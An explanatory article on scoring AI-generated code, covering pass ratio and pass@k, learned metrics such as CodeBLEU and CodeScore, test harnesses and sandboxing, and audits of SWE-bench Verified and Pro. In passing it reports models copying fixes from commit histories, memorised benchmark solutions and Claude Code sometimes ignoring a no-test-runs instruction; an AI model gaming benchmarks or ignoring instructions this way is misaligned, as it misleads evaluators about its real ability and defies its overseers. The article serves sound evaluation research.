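# Execution-based and learned metrics for evaluating generated code

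## Two ways to score a generated program

A language model that writes code takes a description of a task, usually in plain English, and returns a program. Checking whether thousands of these programs work by reading them all is impractical, so researchers have built two kinds of automatic metric. An execution-based metric runs the program on test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A learned metric uses a model that reads the program and predicts whether it is correct, without running it.

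Both kinds of score aim to measure functional correctness, meaning whether a program does what the task demands, whatever the code looks like. No one can check every possible input, so researchers test a sample. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, small checks that each run a piece of code on one input and examine the result. They argued that human developers already judge code this way. Their paper introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, which became a standard benchmark (a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers). HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, and the set of tests for each problem, called its test suite, contains 7.7 tests on average.

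*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a HumanEval problem that Codex got wrong. The function must return the largest negative integer and the smallest positive integer in a list, using None, Python's empty value, for either one that doesn't exist. Codex's program splits the numbers into negatives and positives, replaces an empty group with None, and then crashes when it tries to take the maximum or minimum of None. It gives the right answer on the list 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, −2 but fails on 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7, which has no negative numbers. The paper shows three of the problem's twelve tests, and the program fails two of those three.

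There are two ways to turn such results into a score. The pass ratio is the share of tests that the program passes. Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *CodeScore*, write it in essentially this form, for a suite of T tests:

$$\text{pass ratio} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{output on input } t = \text{expected output } t\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. On the three tests above, Codex's program has a pass ratio of one third. The stricter score, all-tests-pass, is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so Codex's program scores 0. Benchmarks mostly report the stricter score, often as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test.

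The pass ratio distinguishes a nearly correct program from one that fails most tests, but its precision depends on the number of tests. MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, has about three tests per problem, so the ratio has only about four possible values. CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, has about two hundred tests per problem. Even the strict score, which requires passing every test, does not prove that a program is correct, because a finite suite leaves most inputs untested and wrong programs can pass a weak one.

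### Why resemblance to a known solution fails

An older method, which uses fewer resources, compares the generated program with a reference solution, a program already known to be correct. The usual measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that a candidate text shares with a reference text. When applied to code, BLEU compares strings of tokens without accounting for what the code does.

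Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this in *CodeBLEU* by combining BLEU with three other comparisons: a token match that gives keywords five times the weight of other tokens, a match of the two programs' syntax trees, and a match of how values flow between variables. CodeBLEU agreed with programmers' ratings better than BLEU did.

CodeBLEU still scores a broken program far above a correct one in an example from Dong and colleagues. Their reference solution is a bubble sort, which goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. One candidate copies the reference but has `=` where the comparison should have `>`. In Python, a single equals sign assigns a value and cannot serve as a condition, so the program does not start. It scores 0.961 on BLEU and 0.884 on CodeBLEU. Another candidate sorts correctly, but uses different variable names and a flag that stops the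 loop once the list is in order. It scores 0.204 on BLEU and 0.265 on CodeBLEU.

Larger samples support what the hand-picked example suggests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs on four random HumanEval problems and found that the two distributions overlapped considerably. Dristi and Dwyer ran a more direct test in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025). They took 100 pairs of programs that behave identically and 100 pairs in which a small edit had changed the behaviour completely. CodeBLEU averaged 0.49 on the equivalent pairs and 0.97 on the pairs that behaved differently. In a literature search, they also found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation.

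Text similarity does carry some information. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared a range of metrics with the results of running pairs of functions. Every metric had an AUC above 0.80, meaning that a random equivalent pair had more than an 80% chance of scoring above a random non-equivalent one. Dristi and Dwyer's experiment suggests how to reconcile this with the bubble sort example. CodeBLEU gave pairs of programs written for different problems only 0.17, well below the equivalent pairs, so it can distinguish a sorting routine from a date parser. Scoring generated code is harder because all the candidates are attempts at the same problem, and a wrong one may differ from a right one by a single character.

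### What a scorer gets to read

A learned metric can take other inputs besides the program, and its inputs determine where people can use it and which mistakes it can catch.

The least demanding version needs only the task description and the code. *MATCH* (2025) converts both into numerical vectors and measures how well they correspond. An LLM judge, a language model that reasons about a program and states whether it is correct, can also work from these two texts. This approach suits everyday requests, which rarely include a correct solution, but if the description is vague, the judge has to guess what the user wanted.

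A reference solution gives the scorer one correct answer to compare against. Dong and colleagues trained their metric, CodeScore, to predict pass ratios from the description, the reference or both. But a reference can again lead the scorer to favour code that resembles it over code that works. On Dristi and Dwyer's pairs, CodeScore averaged 0.98 for the broken near-copies and 0.59 for the equivalent programs, even though it was trained to predict behaviour.

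A scorer can also read the source of the tests without running them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, gave a language model the program and its tests and had it predict whether each test would pass. The tests specify what the program has to do far more exactly than a description does. This simulated test run needs no machinery for running code, but somebody still has to supply the tests.

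*SWE-bench* (2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 real problem reports, called issues, from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each issue is answered with a patch, a set of edits to an existing repository. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) that a judge given only the issue and the patch cannot inspect any code beyond the changed lines. To address this, they use a method from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026). Before any patch is scored, an agent, meaning a model that can open files and run commands, explores the repository and writes a checklist of weighted requirements. A second model, with no access to the repository, marks each patch against the checklist, and the score is the weighted share of requirements that the patch meets. The agent explores the repository only once per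 task, regardless of how many patches are scored.

### Tests that people curate and tests that models write

"Execution-based" can mean two different things, depending on where the tests come from.

Benchmarks use curated tests, which people wrote or at least checked, and normally hide them from the model being evaluated. MBPP originally put its assertions in the prompt and then scored the answer with the same assertions. Cassano and colleagues removed them from the prompt so that they could serve as hidden tests. SWE-bench takes its tests from the projects' history. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), SWE-bench's builders started from code changes that developers had merged to fix an issue and that also altered the tests, then ran those tests to confirm that they failed before the fix and passed after it.

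A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a function has no hidden test suite, but a model can write one. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the same model write both the candidate programs and the tests, then runs every program on every test. Some of the generated tests are wrong, so counting passes is not enough. CodeT therefore groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6 and rank above a lone program that passes four tests and scores 4. The reasoning is that correct programs agree with one another, whereas incorrect ones tend to fail in different ways.

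With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%. Both percentages come from HumanEval's curated tests, and the generated tests were used only to choose the answer.

Running a generated test compares the program's actual output with a model's guess at the right answer. CodeT makes the strong assumption that programs and tests are independent samples, even though one model writes both. If the model misreads the problem description, the same mistake could easily appear in the program and the test, and the two would agree. Writing the tests was also the largest overhead when *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) reran CodeT with up to 500 tests per problem on an extended HumanEval.

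### Three uses with different demands

People use these scores to compare models on a benchmark, pick one program from many candidates, and reward a model during training. A metric that works well for one of these uses can fail for another.

When comparing models, a score has to mean the same thing for each one. A metric that slightly overrates every model equally leaves the ranking intact, but one that gives higher scores to a particular coding style can change it. Scores also have to be comparable across problems, which is difficult. Gerek and colleagues warn that their raw checklist scores are comparable only between patches marked against the same checklist, because another checklist may sample different requirements.

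Picking a program is less demanding, since only the top-ranked candidate counts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and with 100 attempts each it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. Choosing the attempt with the highest average probability per token, which requires no tests, solved 44.5%. A better scorer choosing from the same attempts could raise that figure to as much as 77.5%.

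Training is the most demanding use of a score, because the model adjusts itself to whatever scores highly. Each training step involves scoring many programs, including mediocre ones that would never have reached the top of a list. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward models, which give each attempt a single number that is higher when the attempt is more likely to be correct. When used to pick among attempts, they improved a coding agent's results by almost the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%. When used as training rewards, one supported steady improvement, but with the other, training became unstable and collapsed. The second model was worse at separating correct from incorrect attempts across the whole range, and its scores matched the actual chance of success less closely.

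Plesner and colleagues found a similar spread with simulated test runs. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with the pass ratio as the reward. Its score on held-out problems, essentially the average pass ratio, was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 when real tests supplied the reward. The peak was 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model predicted the test results and 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model did. They trained Qwen3 8B only once with each predictor, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the smaller predictor clearly led to a much lower score.

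### Observation against prediction

Running tests on a program shows what it does. According to Dong and colleagues, this requires writing enough tests, installing the program's dependencies, paying for the computation, and isolating code that might delete files or do worse damage. For HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues built a sandbox that cut programs off from the host machine and most of the network. Gerek and colleagues note that for a company's own repositories, the cost of a working environment is unknown in advance and recurs with each repository.

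A predictor avoids this work when scoring and is often cheaper per program, though that depends on what it replaces. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured speed and accuracy on CodeContests, choosing among 64 candidates from Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. They ran the tests on 64 processor cores and the reward model on one A6000 graphics card, which cost roughly the same per hour.

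| Method of choosing | Programs per second | Problems where the chosen program was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full test suite | 2.95 | 20.7% |
| Reward model alone (1.5 billion parameters) | 22.5 | 6.3% |
| One real test, then the most common surviving program | 131.7 | 15.7% |

The reward model was more than seven times as fast as the full test suite but much less accurate. Running a single real test was both faster and more accurate than the reward model. This comparison favours tests because the programs are small and start almost instantly, and the benchmark supplies the test. The reward model is more useful when starting the environment takes minutes or when no test exists.

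The two methods also make different kinds of errors. Running fewer tests misses more bugs, in a way that Orlanski and colleagues call predictable. A reward model can give a high score to a program with an obvious defect, and the user cannot detect the error from the score alone.

Predictors also depend on tests for their own training. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that worked slightly better than real tests as a training reward for Qwen3-8B-Base, which averaged 38.6 over four benchmarks with the reward model and 37.0 with tests. But to teach the reward model to tell right programs from wrong ones, they had first run curated test suites on a model's attempts at 24,000 problems.

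## Running the tests

Researchers train and evaluate learned metrics against test results, so errors in those results affect both the metrics and their evaluation. Producing a result takes several steps, and a fault in any of them can make a correct program fail or an incorrect one pass.

### From a model's answer to a recorded result

The harness, the software that runs an evaluation, first has to find the code in the model's answer. Codex completed text and would continue past the end of the requested function, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues stopped it as soon as it began a new line with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign. A chat model surrounds its code with explanation, which the harness has to remove. If this step goes wrong, a correct program fails with a syntax error.

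The harness then needs an environment with the right language version and libraries. For HumanEval this is little more than Python itself.

The next step is to isolate the program, usually in a container, which is a packaged environment with its own files and libraries. Chen, Tworek and colleagues considered ordinary containers too weak for the HumanEval sandbox, because containers can share resources with the host machine and a malicious program might use those resources to break out. They chose gVisor, which emulates the host's resources so that the program never touches the real ones.

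Isolation also protects the score from copied solutions. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI blocks network access during its runs and deletes all project history later than the issue, because that history contains the human fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

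A program stuck in an endless loop never returns, so the harness also needs a time limit, after which it stops the program and records a failure. The limit should be well above the reference solution's running time on the same hardware, because a busy machine can slow a correct program enough to make it fail.

It helps if the harness records why each test failed. A wrong output comes from an error in the program, but a missing library usually doesn't, and you can't tell the two apart later if the harness stores only "fail".

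Finally, the harness combines the outcomes into a pass ratio or an all-tests-pass score. Some benchmarks report both. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. As Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes, the benchmark grades each attempt by the fraction of tests passed, but counts a task as resolved only when every test passes. Partial credit is most useful when almost no programs pass every test. The original results for APPS, a 2021 set of competition-style problems, included the share of tests passed because so few programs were fully correct that the strict score was too noisy.

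### Estimating pass@k

If a model has probability *p* of writing a correct program for a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass@k estimates this probability. Sampling just *k* programs and checking whether any passes gives only a yes or no for each problem, and that result varies a lot from one run to the next.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead generated more programs than they needed: 200 per problem, for values of *k* up to 100. If *n* is the number of programs and *c* the number that pass every test, their estimate for one problem is

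$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from the *n*, and the top is the number of those choices that contain only wrong programs. The fraction is therefore the share of choices in which every program is wrong, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one correct program.

Take 10 samples, of which 3 are correct. For *k* = 1, there are 10 possible draws and 7 of them are wrong, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven wrong ones:

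$$\text{pass@}5 = 1 - \frac{21}{252} = 0.917$$

With *k* = 8 the estimate is exactly 1, since seven wrong programs can't fill a draw of eight.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. Any *k* of the *n* samples are independent attempts by the model, so they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible draws of *k* samples that contain only failures, so its expected value is also (1 − *p*)^*k*.

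Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, well below 0.917. This is equivalent to putting each program back after drawing it, so the same wrong program can come up twice. The bias arises because (1 − *p*)^*k* is convex, so underestimating *p* raises it more than overestimating *p* by the same amount lowers it.

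The counts in the formula become enormous when *n* is 200, so the published code multiplies small terms instead:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

For the example, this is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 1/12, the same as 21/252.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its problems. The estimates have to be computed for each problem before averaging. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 0.5, but applying the shortcut to its average success rate would give a pass@10 of 0.999.

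Two pass@k figures are comparable only if the sampling settings suit the value of *k*. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random, so its attempts vary more. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Stopping at the first failure

Pass@k counts a program as correct only if it passes every test, so the harness can stop at the first failure without changing the score. On a suite of 200 tests, a program that fails the third test then needs 3 runs instead of 200. A correct program still needs all 200, so stopping early saves the most runs when most candidates are wrong and the tests they are most likely to fail come first.

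Stopping early loses the pass ratio, which is needed to train pass-ratio predictors such as CodeScore. Complete results also help with checking the test suite. If many programs pass 199 tests and fail the same remaining one, a person should check whether the programs share a bug or the test requires something that the task description doesn't mention.

### What a repository adds

Unlike a standalone HumanEval function, a SWE-bench patch changes a project with its own dependencies, configuration and existing tests. Each SWE-bench task therefore needs its own container, with the project as it was before the fix and the library versions it required at the time. The harness starts a clean copy of the container, applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the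 original code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they show whether a patch has broken something else. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test in both sets, and the model sees neither set while it works.

Even reading the results is harder at this scale. SWE-bench's harness extracts them from a text log, using hand-written patterns for each project. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that these patterns often misread the log. For one task in the web framework Django, the log entry for a single test ran over two lines, and the harness recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. They examined SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after software developers had checked the tests and issue descriptions. Correcting the log reader alone changed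 the lists of expected results for 271 of the 500 tasks and showed that 79 patches counted as successes were wrong.

### Tests that let wrong programs pass

The most familiar fault in a test suite is that it omits the inputs on which a program fails. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe a HumanEval problem that asks for the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. It passed all of HumanEval's tests because the elements happened to come out in order on those inputs.

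Their remedy, EvalPlus, is now mainly of historical interest for its scores, but later work still builds on its design. It has four parts:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing tests, then proposes difficult inputs.
2. A faster program makes many variations of these inputs according to their type. It might add 1 to an integer, repeat an item in a list or delete part of a string.
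3. Conditions attached to each problem, such as *n* > 0, remove invalid inputs, on which the reference solution's behaviour means nothing.
4. The harness runs the candidate and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares their outputs, so nobody has to write out the expected answers.

Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764.1. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on *k*. The ranking also changed, with two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beating ChatGPT on the larger suite but not on the original. The method relies on a correct reference solution for each problem, and Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's own solutions were wrong.

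Most of the new tests were redundant. A reduced suite kept just enough tests to execute the same branches of the code, detect the same artificial bugs and reject the same wrong programs from other models. It averaged 16.1 tests per problem, 47 times fewer than the full version, and was about as effective.

Varying inputs in this way doesn't work for repositories, where a test is a piece of code that must import the right modules and sit in the right file. UTBoost uses a language model to write the tests (GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments). The model picks a file, then a function, then a range of lines where a new test belongs, and writes the test. The harness runs it on both the reference patch and a candidate that passed the original suite. If the results differ, two of the researchers examine the case. In one such case, from the plotting library Seaborn, a curve-fitting function had to handle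 missing data. The original test covered only data missing from both inputs, and a patch that passed it raised an error when data was missing from just one.

UTBoost found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, even though developers had already reviewed the tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong. On the December 2024 leaderboard, Amazon's Q Developer agent led another agent, devlo, by 55.0% to 54.2%. After corrections to the tests and the log reader, they tied at 53.6%. UTBoost compares an agent's passing patch with the reference patch, so it can't examine tasks that no agent has solved.

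In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write new tests instead of waiting for agents to make mistakes. They used program analysis to find lines affected by the reference patch that no test executed, and added tests for those lines. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed the tests, and more tests to catch them. Three language models voted on whether each patch was wrong. If they judged a patch correct but a test rejected it, SWE-ABS loosened the test.

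They applied both sets of added tests to 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025, all of which had passed the original tests:

| Added tests | Tasks where a passing patch now failed | Patches rejected | Average fall in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 | 0.70 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with over-specific new tests | 206 of 500 | 1,683 | 11.22 |
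| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | 251 of 500 | 2,184 | 14.56 |

The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Most of the effect came from asking a strong model for more tests, which alone exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised the total to 198, and using the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, so that benchmark's harder tasks did not come with stronger tests.

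The paper describes all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect, which is debatable. Its opening example is a Django issue about passing a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text, and 25 agent patches without the conversion failed a new test that used a numeric password. According to the paper's summary, the issue requested only a change in how Django starts the other program. Whether a correct patch must handle numeric passwords is a matter of judgement, and here the reference patch's behaviour was taken as the standard. The direction of the result is still convincing, since the fall remains above 11 points without the 53 doubtful tasks.

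Adding more tests of ordinary behaviour won't catch every kind of fault. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks with GPT-4o-mini on security tasks. Across 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 cases where the code passed the available checks but was still insecure.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also require more than the task does, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified distinguishes two ways this happens. A narrow test accepts only one implementation. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. If a working solution uses a different name, the import fails before any test runs. A wide test checks behaviour that the issue didn't request. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a code change that fixed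 three separate problems. The tests check all three, but the issue describes only one.

Both faults arise because a developer wrote the tests to confirm a particular change, already knowing what the change was. An overly specific test usually shows up as an import error or as many different models failing the same assertion, while a weak test produces no visible symptom.

Strengthening a suite makes this fault more likely, as the 53 tasks in SWE-ABS illustrate. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off directly in *SWEPATCHTEST*. They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 repository tasks and used the official tests to label each one correct or incorrect. Then they had 12 combinations of agent and model write their own tests for each issue, and ran those tests on all the patches.

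GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches on average but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. The benchmark's main score, the joint validation rate, is the share of tasks for which the tests fail on the original code, pass on the reference patch, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. GPT-5.6-sol scored highest, at 9.21%. Its tests met the first two conditions, which earlier benchmarks had treated as sufficient, on 59.29% of tasks.

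The joint score is harsh, since one misjudged patch among more than a hundred fails the task, and Lu and colleagues had removed the issues that models found easy. These caveats don't apply to the 50.20% figure, which means that someone using these tests to filter patches would have thrown away about half the good ones.

The official labels aren't perfect either. In a task from the web server Caddy, only the official tests checked the order of network addresses, and only the generated tests required an error for an empty setting. The issue specified neither behaviour, so some of the measured disagreement comes from each set of tests adding its own requirements.

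### Results that change between runs

A flaky test gives different results on the same code, for example because it depends on the time, the test order or a network service. Flaky tests are a bigger problem when a program must pass every test to count as correct. If each of 200 tests fails by accident once in a thousand runs, a correct program passes all of them only 82% of the time.

Test environments cause similar problems. OpenAI found that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail depending on the operating system or Python version. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some have tests that need network access, and others list library versions that conflict with the project. Other organisations have also excluded tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI calculates that its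 omissions could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points for GPT-5 Mini, its only example.

Evaluators can detect these faults by running programs whose results are already known. The reference solution should pass every time on the same machines and under the same load as the real evaluation, and any failure points to a problem with the test or the environment. A program that does nothing should fail. ProgramBench keeps only the tests that the original program passes and a dummy program fails.

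The harness needs a third outcome besides pass and fail. Lu and colleagues mark a run as unresolved if it never finishes or if the infrastructure breaks, and they repeat runs with inconsistent results. A test suite gets credit for rejecting a patch only if the failure is stable and comes from the program's behaviour. An unresolved run earns no credit but stays in the total, so a suite can't improve its score by crashing. For training a learned metric, it would make more sense to leave unresolved runs out, because labelling them "wrong" would teach the model to treat infrastructure failures as faults in the program.

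### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

For about a year and a half, developers of new models routinely reported their SWE-bench Verified scores. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped doing so and advised others to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

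OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Narrow tests affected 35.5% of the audited tasks and wide tests 18.8%, and the rest of the faulty tasks had various other problems. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard to pass, but the faulty tasks still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest score possible without cheating would be about 84%, barely above what the best models had reached.

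OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the benchmark's problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some human fixes from memory. Contamination and over-specific tests make each other worse. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that remembers the fix therefore passes a test that a model working only from the issue may fail.

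OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation within the year, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by engineers flagged 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review, which suggests that weak tests are harder to spot by inspection than other faults. Another full audit, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

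Epoch AI still publishes results on SWE-bench Verified, but labels them "Flawed". *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Anyone who uses SWE-bench labels to evaluate a learned metric also needs this information, because when the metric and the tests disagree about a patch, the tests may be wrong.

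### When running code helps an agent repair it

Coding agents also run tests while they work, to find a bug or to check a fix before submitting it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, studied how much this helps. They counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. They then ran a controlled experiment with three agents on 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Each agent attempted each task under five conditions, from no test runs to unlimited runs. The official tests scored every final patch, so the experiment measures the value of running code as feedback, not as a way of scoring.

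| Agent and model | Tasks | No runs allowed | Budget of one run | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 61% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 68% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 14% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 17% | 14% |

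For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's current coding agent, not the 2021 model), allowing unlimited runs instead of banning them raised the solve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The ban cut Claude Code's token use by more than half. It was mostly an instruction, which Claude Code sometimes ignored. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands outright on the Verified tasks, Claude Code solved 63%, compared with 67% with unlimited runs. With only 100 tasks per cell, the results are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The researchers could show statistically that the two conditions were within five points of each other only for Codex on Verified.

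One reason for the small effect is that the agents rarely needed to run anything to find the bug. On tasks that the commercial agents solved both with and without test runs, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. The other reason is that the agents checked their fixes with weak tests. Of the tasks that Claude Code failed in both conditions after testing its patch, its own tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases, compared with 100% for Codex.

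Across 600 pairs of agent and task, letting agents run code without limit turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. Running code didn't help more with complicated bugs than with simple ones. The clearest gain came from allowing the weakest model, Qwen2.5-Coder, a single run. With unlimited runs, test output filled its context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, and it often submitted no patch.

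Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, reached a similar result using a different method. They changed the instructions of four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The number of Verified tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and the difference was not significant for any model. In their baseline runs, GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

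Contamination may explain part of both findings, since a model that has memorized a fix gains little from running it. Lin and colleagues reply that the patches written with and without test runs were seldom identical, and that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates Verified. The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Verified is a selection from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, and the fixes were public on GitHub before that. The experiment also covers only bug fixes in well-known Python projects, and Lin and colleagues note that running code may matter more for making a program faster or finding a security hole.

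## Training a model to predict test results

To train a predictor, researchers generate many programs with language models, run them on tests, and store each result as a label. They then adjust the predictor to reduce its loss, which grows as its scores move away from the labels. Because the labels are test results, the predictor learns to predict those results, including any that are wrong.

Predictor designs differ in their outputs and in how the loss compares those outputs with labels. One early design used no test labels, which makes it a useful baseline for the others.

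### Comparing code as vectors

In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) compare a candidate program with a reference solution. They started from CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, and trained a separate version for each of five programming languages to fill in hidden tokens in files from GitHub. Each version learns which tokens appear in similar surroundings, but the data doesn't label programs as working or broken.

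The metric has four steps:

1. Attach the task description to the reference and, separately, to the candidate. The model converts each text into a list of vectors, one per token.
2. Discard the vectors for the description and for punctuation. The description has already influenced the vectors of the code that follows it.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every candidate token with every reference token. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
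4. Find the best match for each candidate token and average these to get the precision, *P*. Do the same for each reference token to get the recall, *R*.

For comparisons with test results, Zhou and colleagues combined the two in a way that gives recall more weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P R}{9P + R}$$

A candidate with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 scores 0.62, while one with precision 0.6 and recall 0.9 scores 0.86. Leaving out something from the reference therefore lowers the score more than adding something extra. The more common F1 score weights precision and recall equally and would give both candidates 0.72.

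Matching vectors instead of exact words lets the metric pair `math.sqrt(x)` with `x ** 0.5`, which both compute a square root. The paper also pairs `shutil.rmtree(folder)` with `os.rmdir(folder)` as two ways to delete a folder, but this example exposes a weakness because `os.rmdir` fails unless the folder is empty, whereas `shutil.rmtree` also deletes the contents. A test with a single file in the folder would distinguish them, but training a model to fill in hidden tokens does little to teach it the difference.

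*MATCH* (2025) adds test labels and drops the reference solution. One encoder turns the task description into a vector and another does the same for the program. The score *f* is the cosine similarity of the two, between −1 and 1. Training is contrastive, which means that it pulls a description towards programs that solve the task and pushes it away from programs that don't. The loss for one program is

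$$L = \begin{cases} 1 - f & \text{if the program passed its tests} \\ \max(0,\, f - m) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

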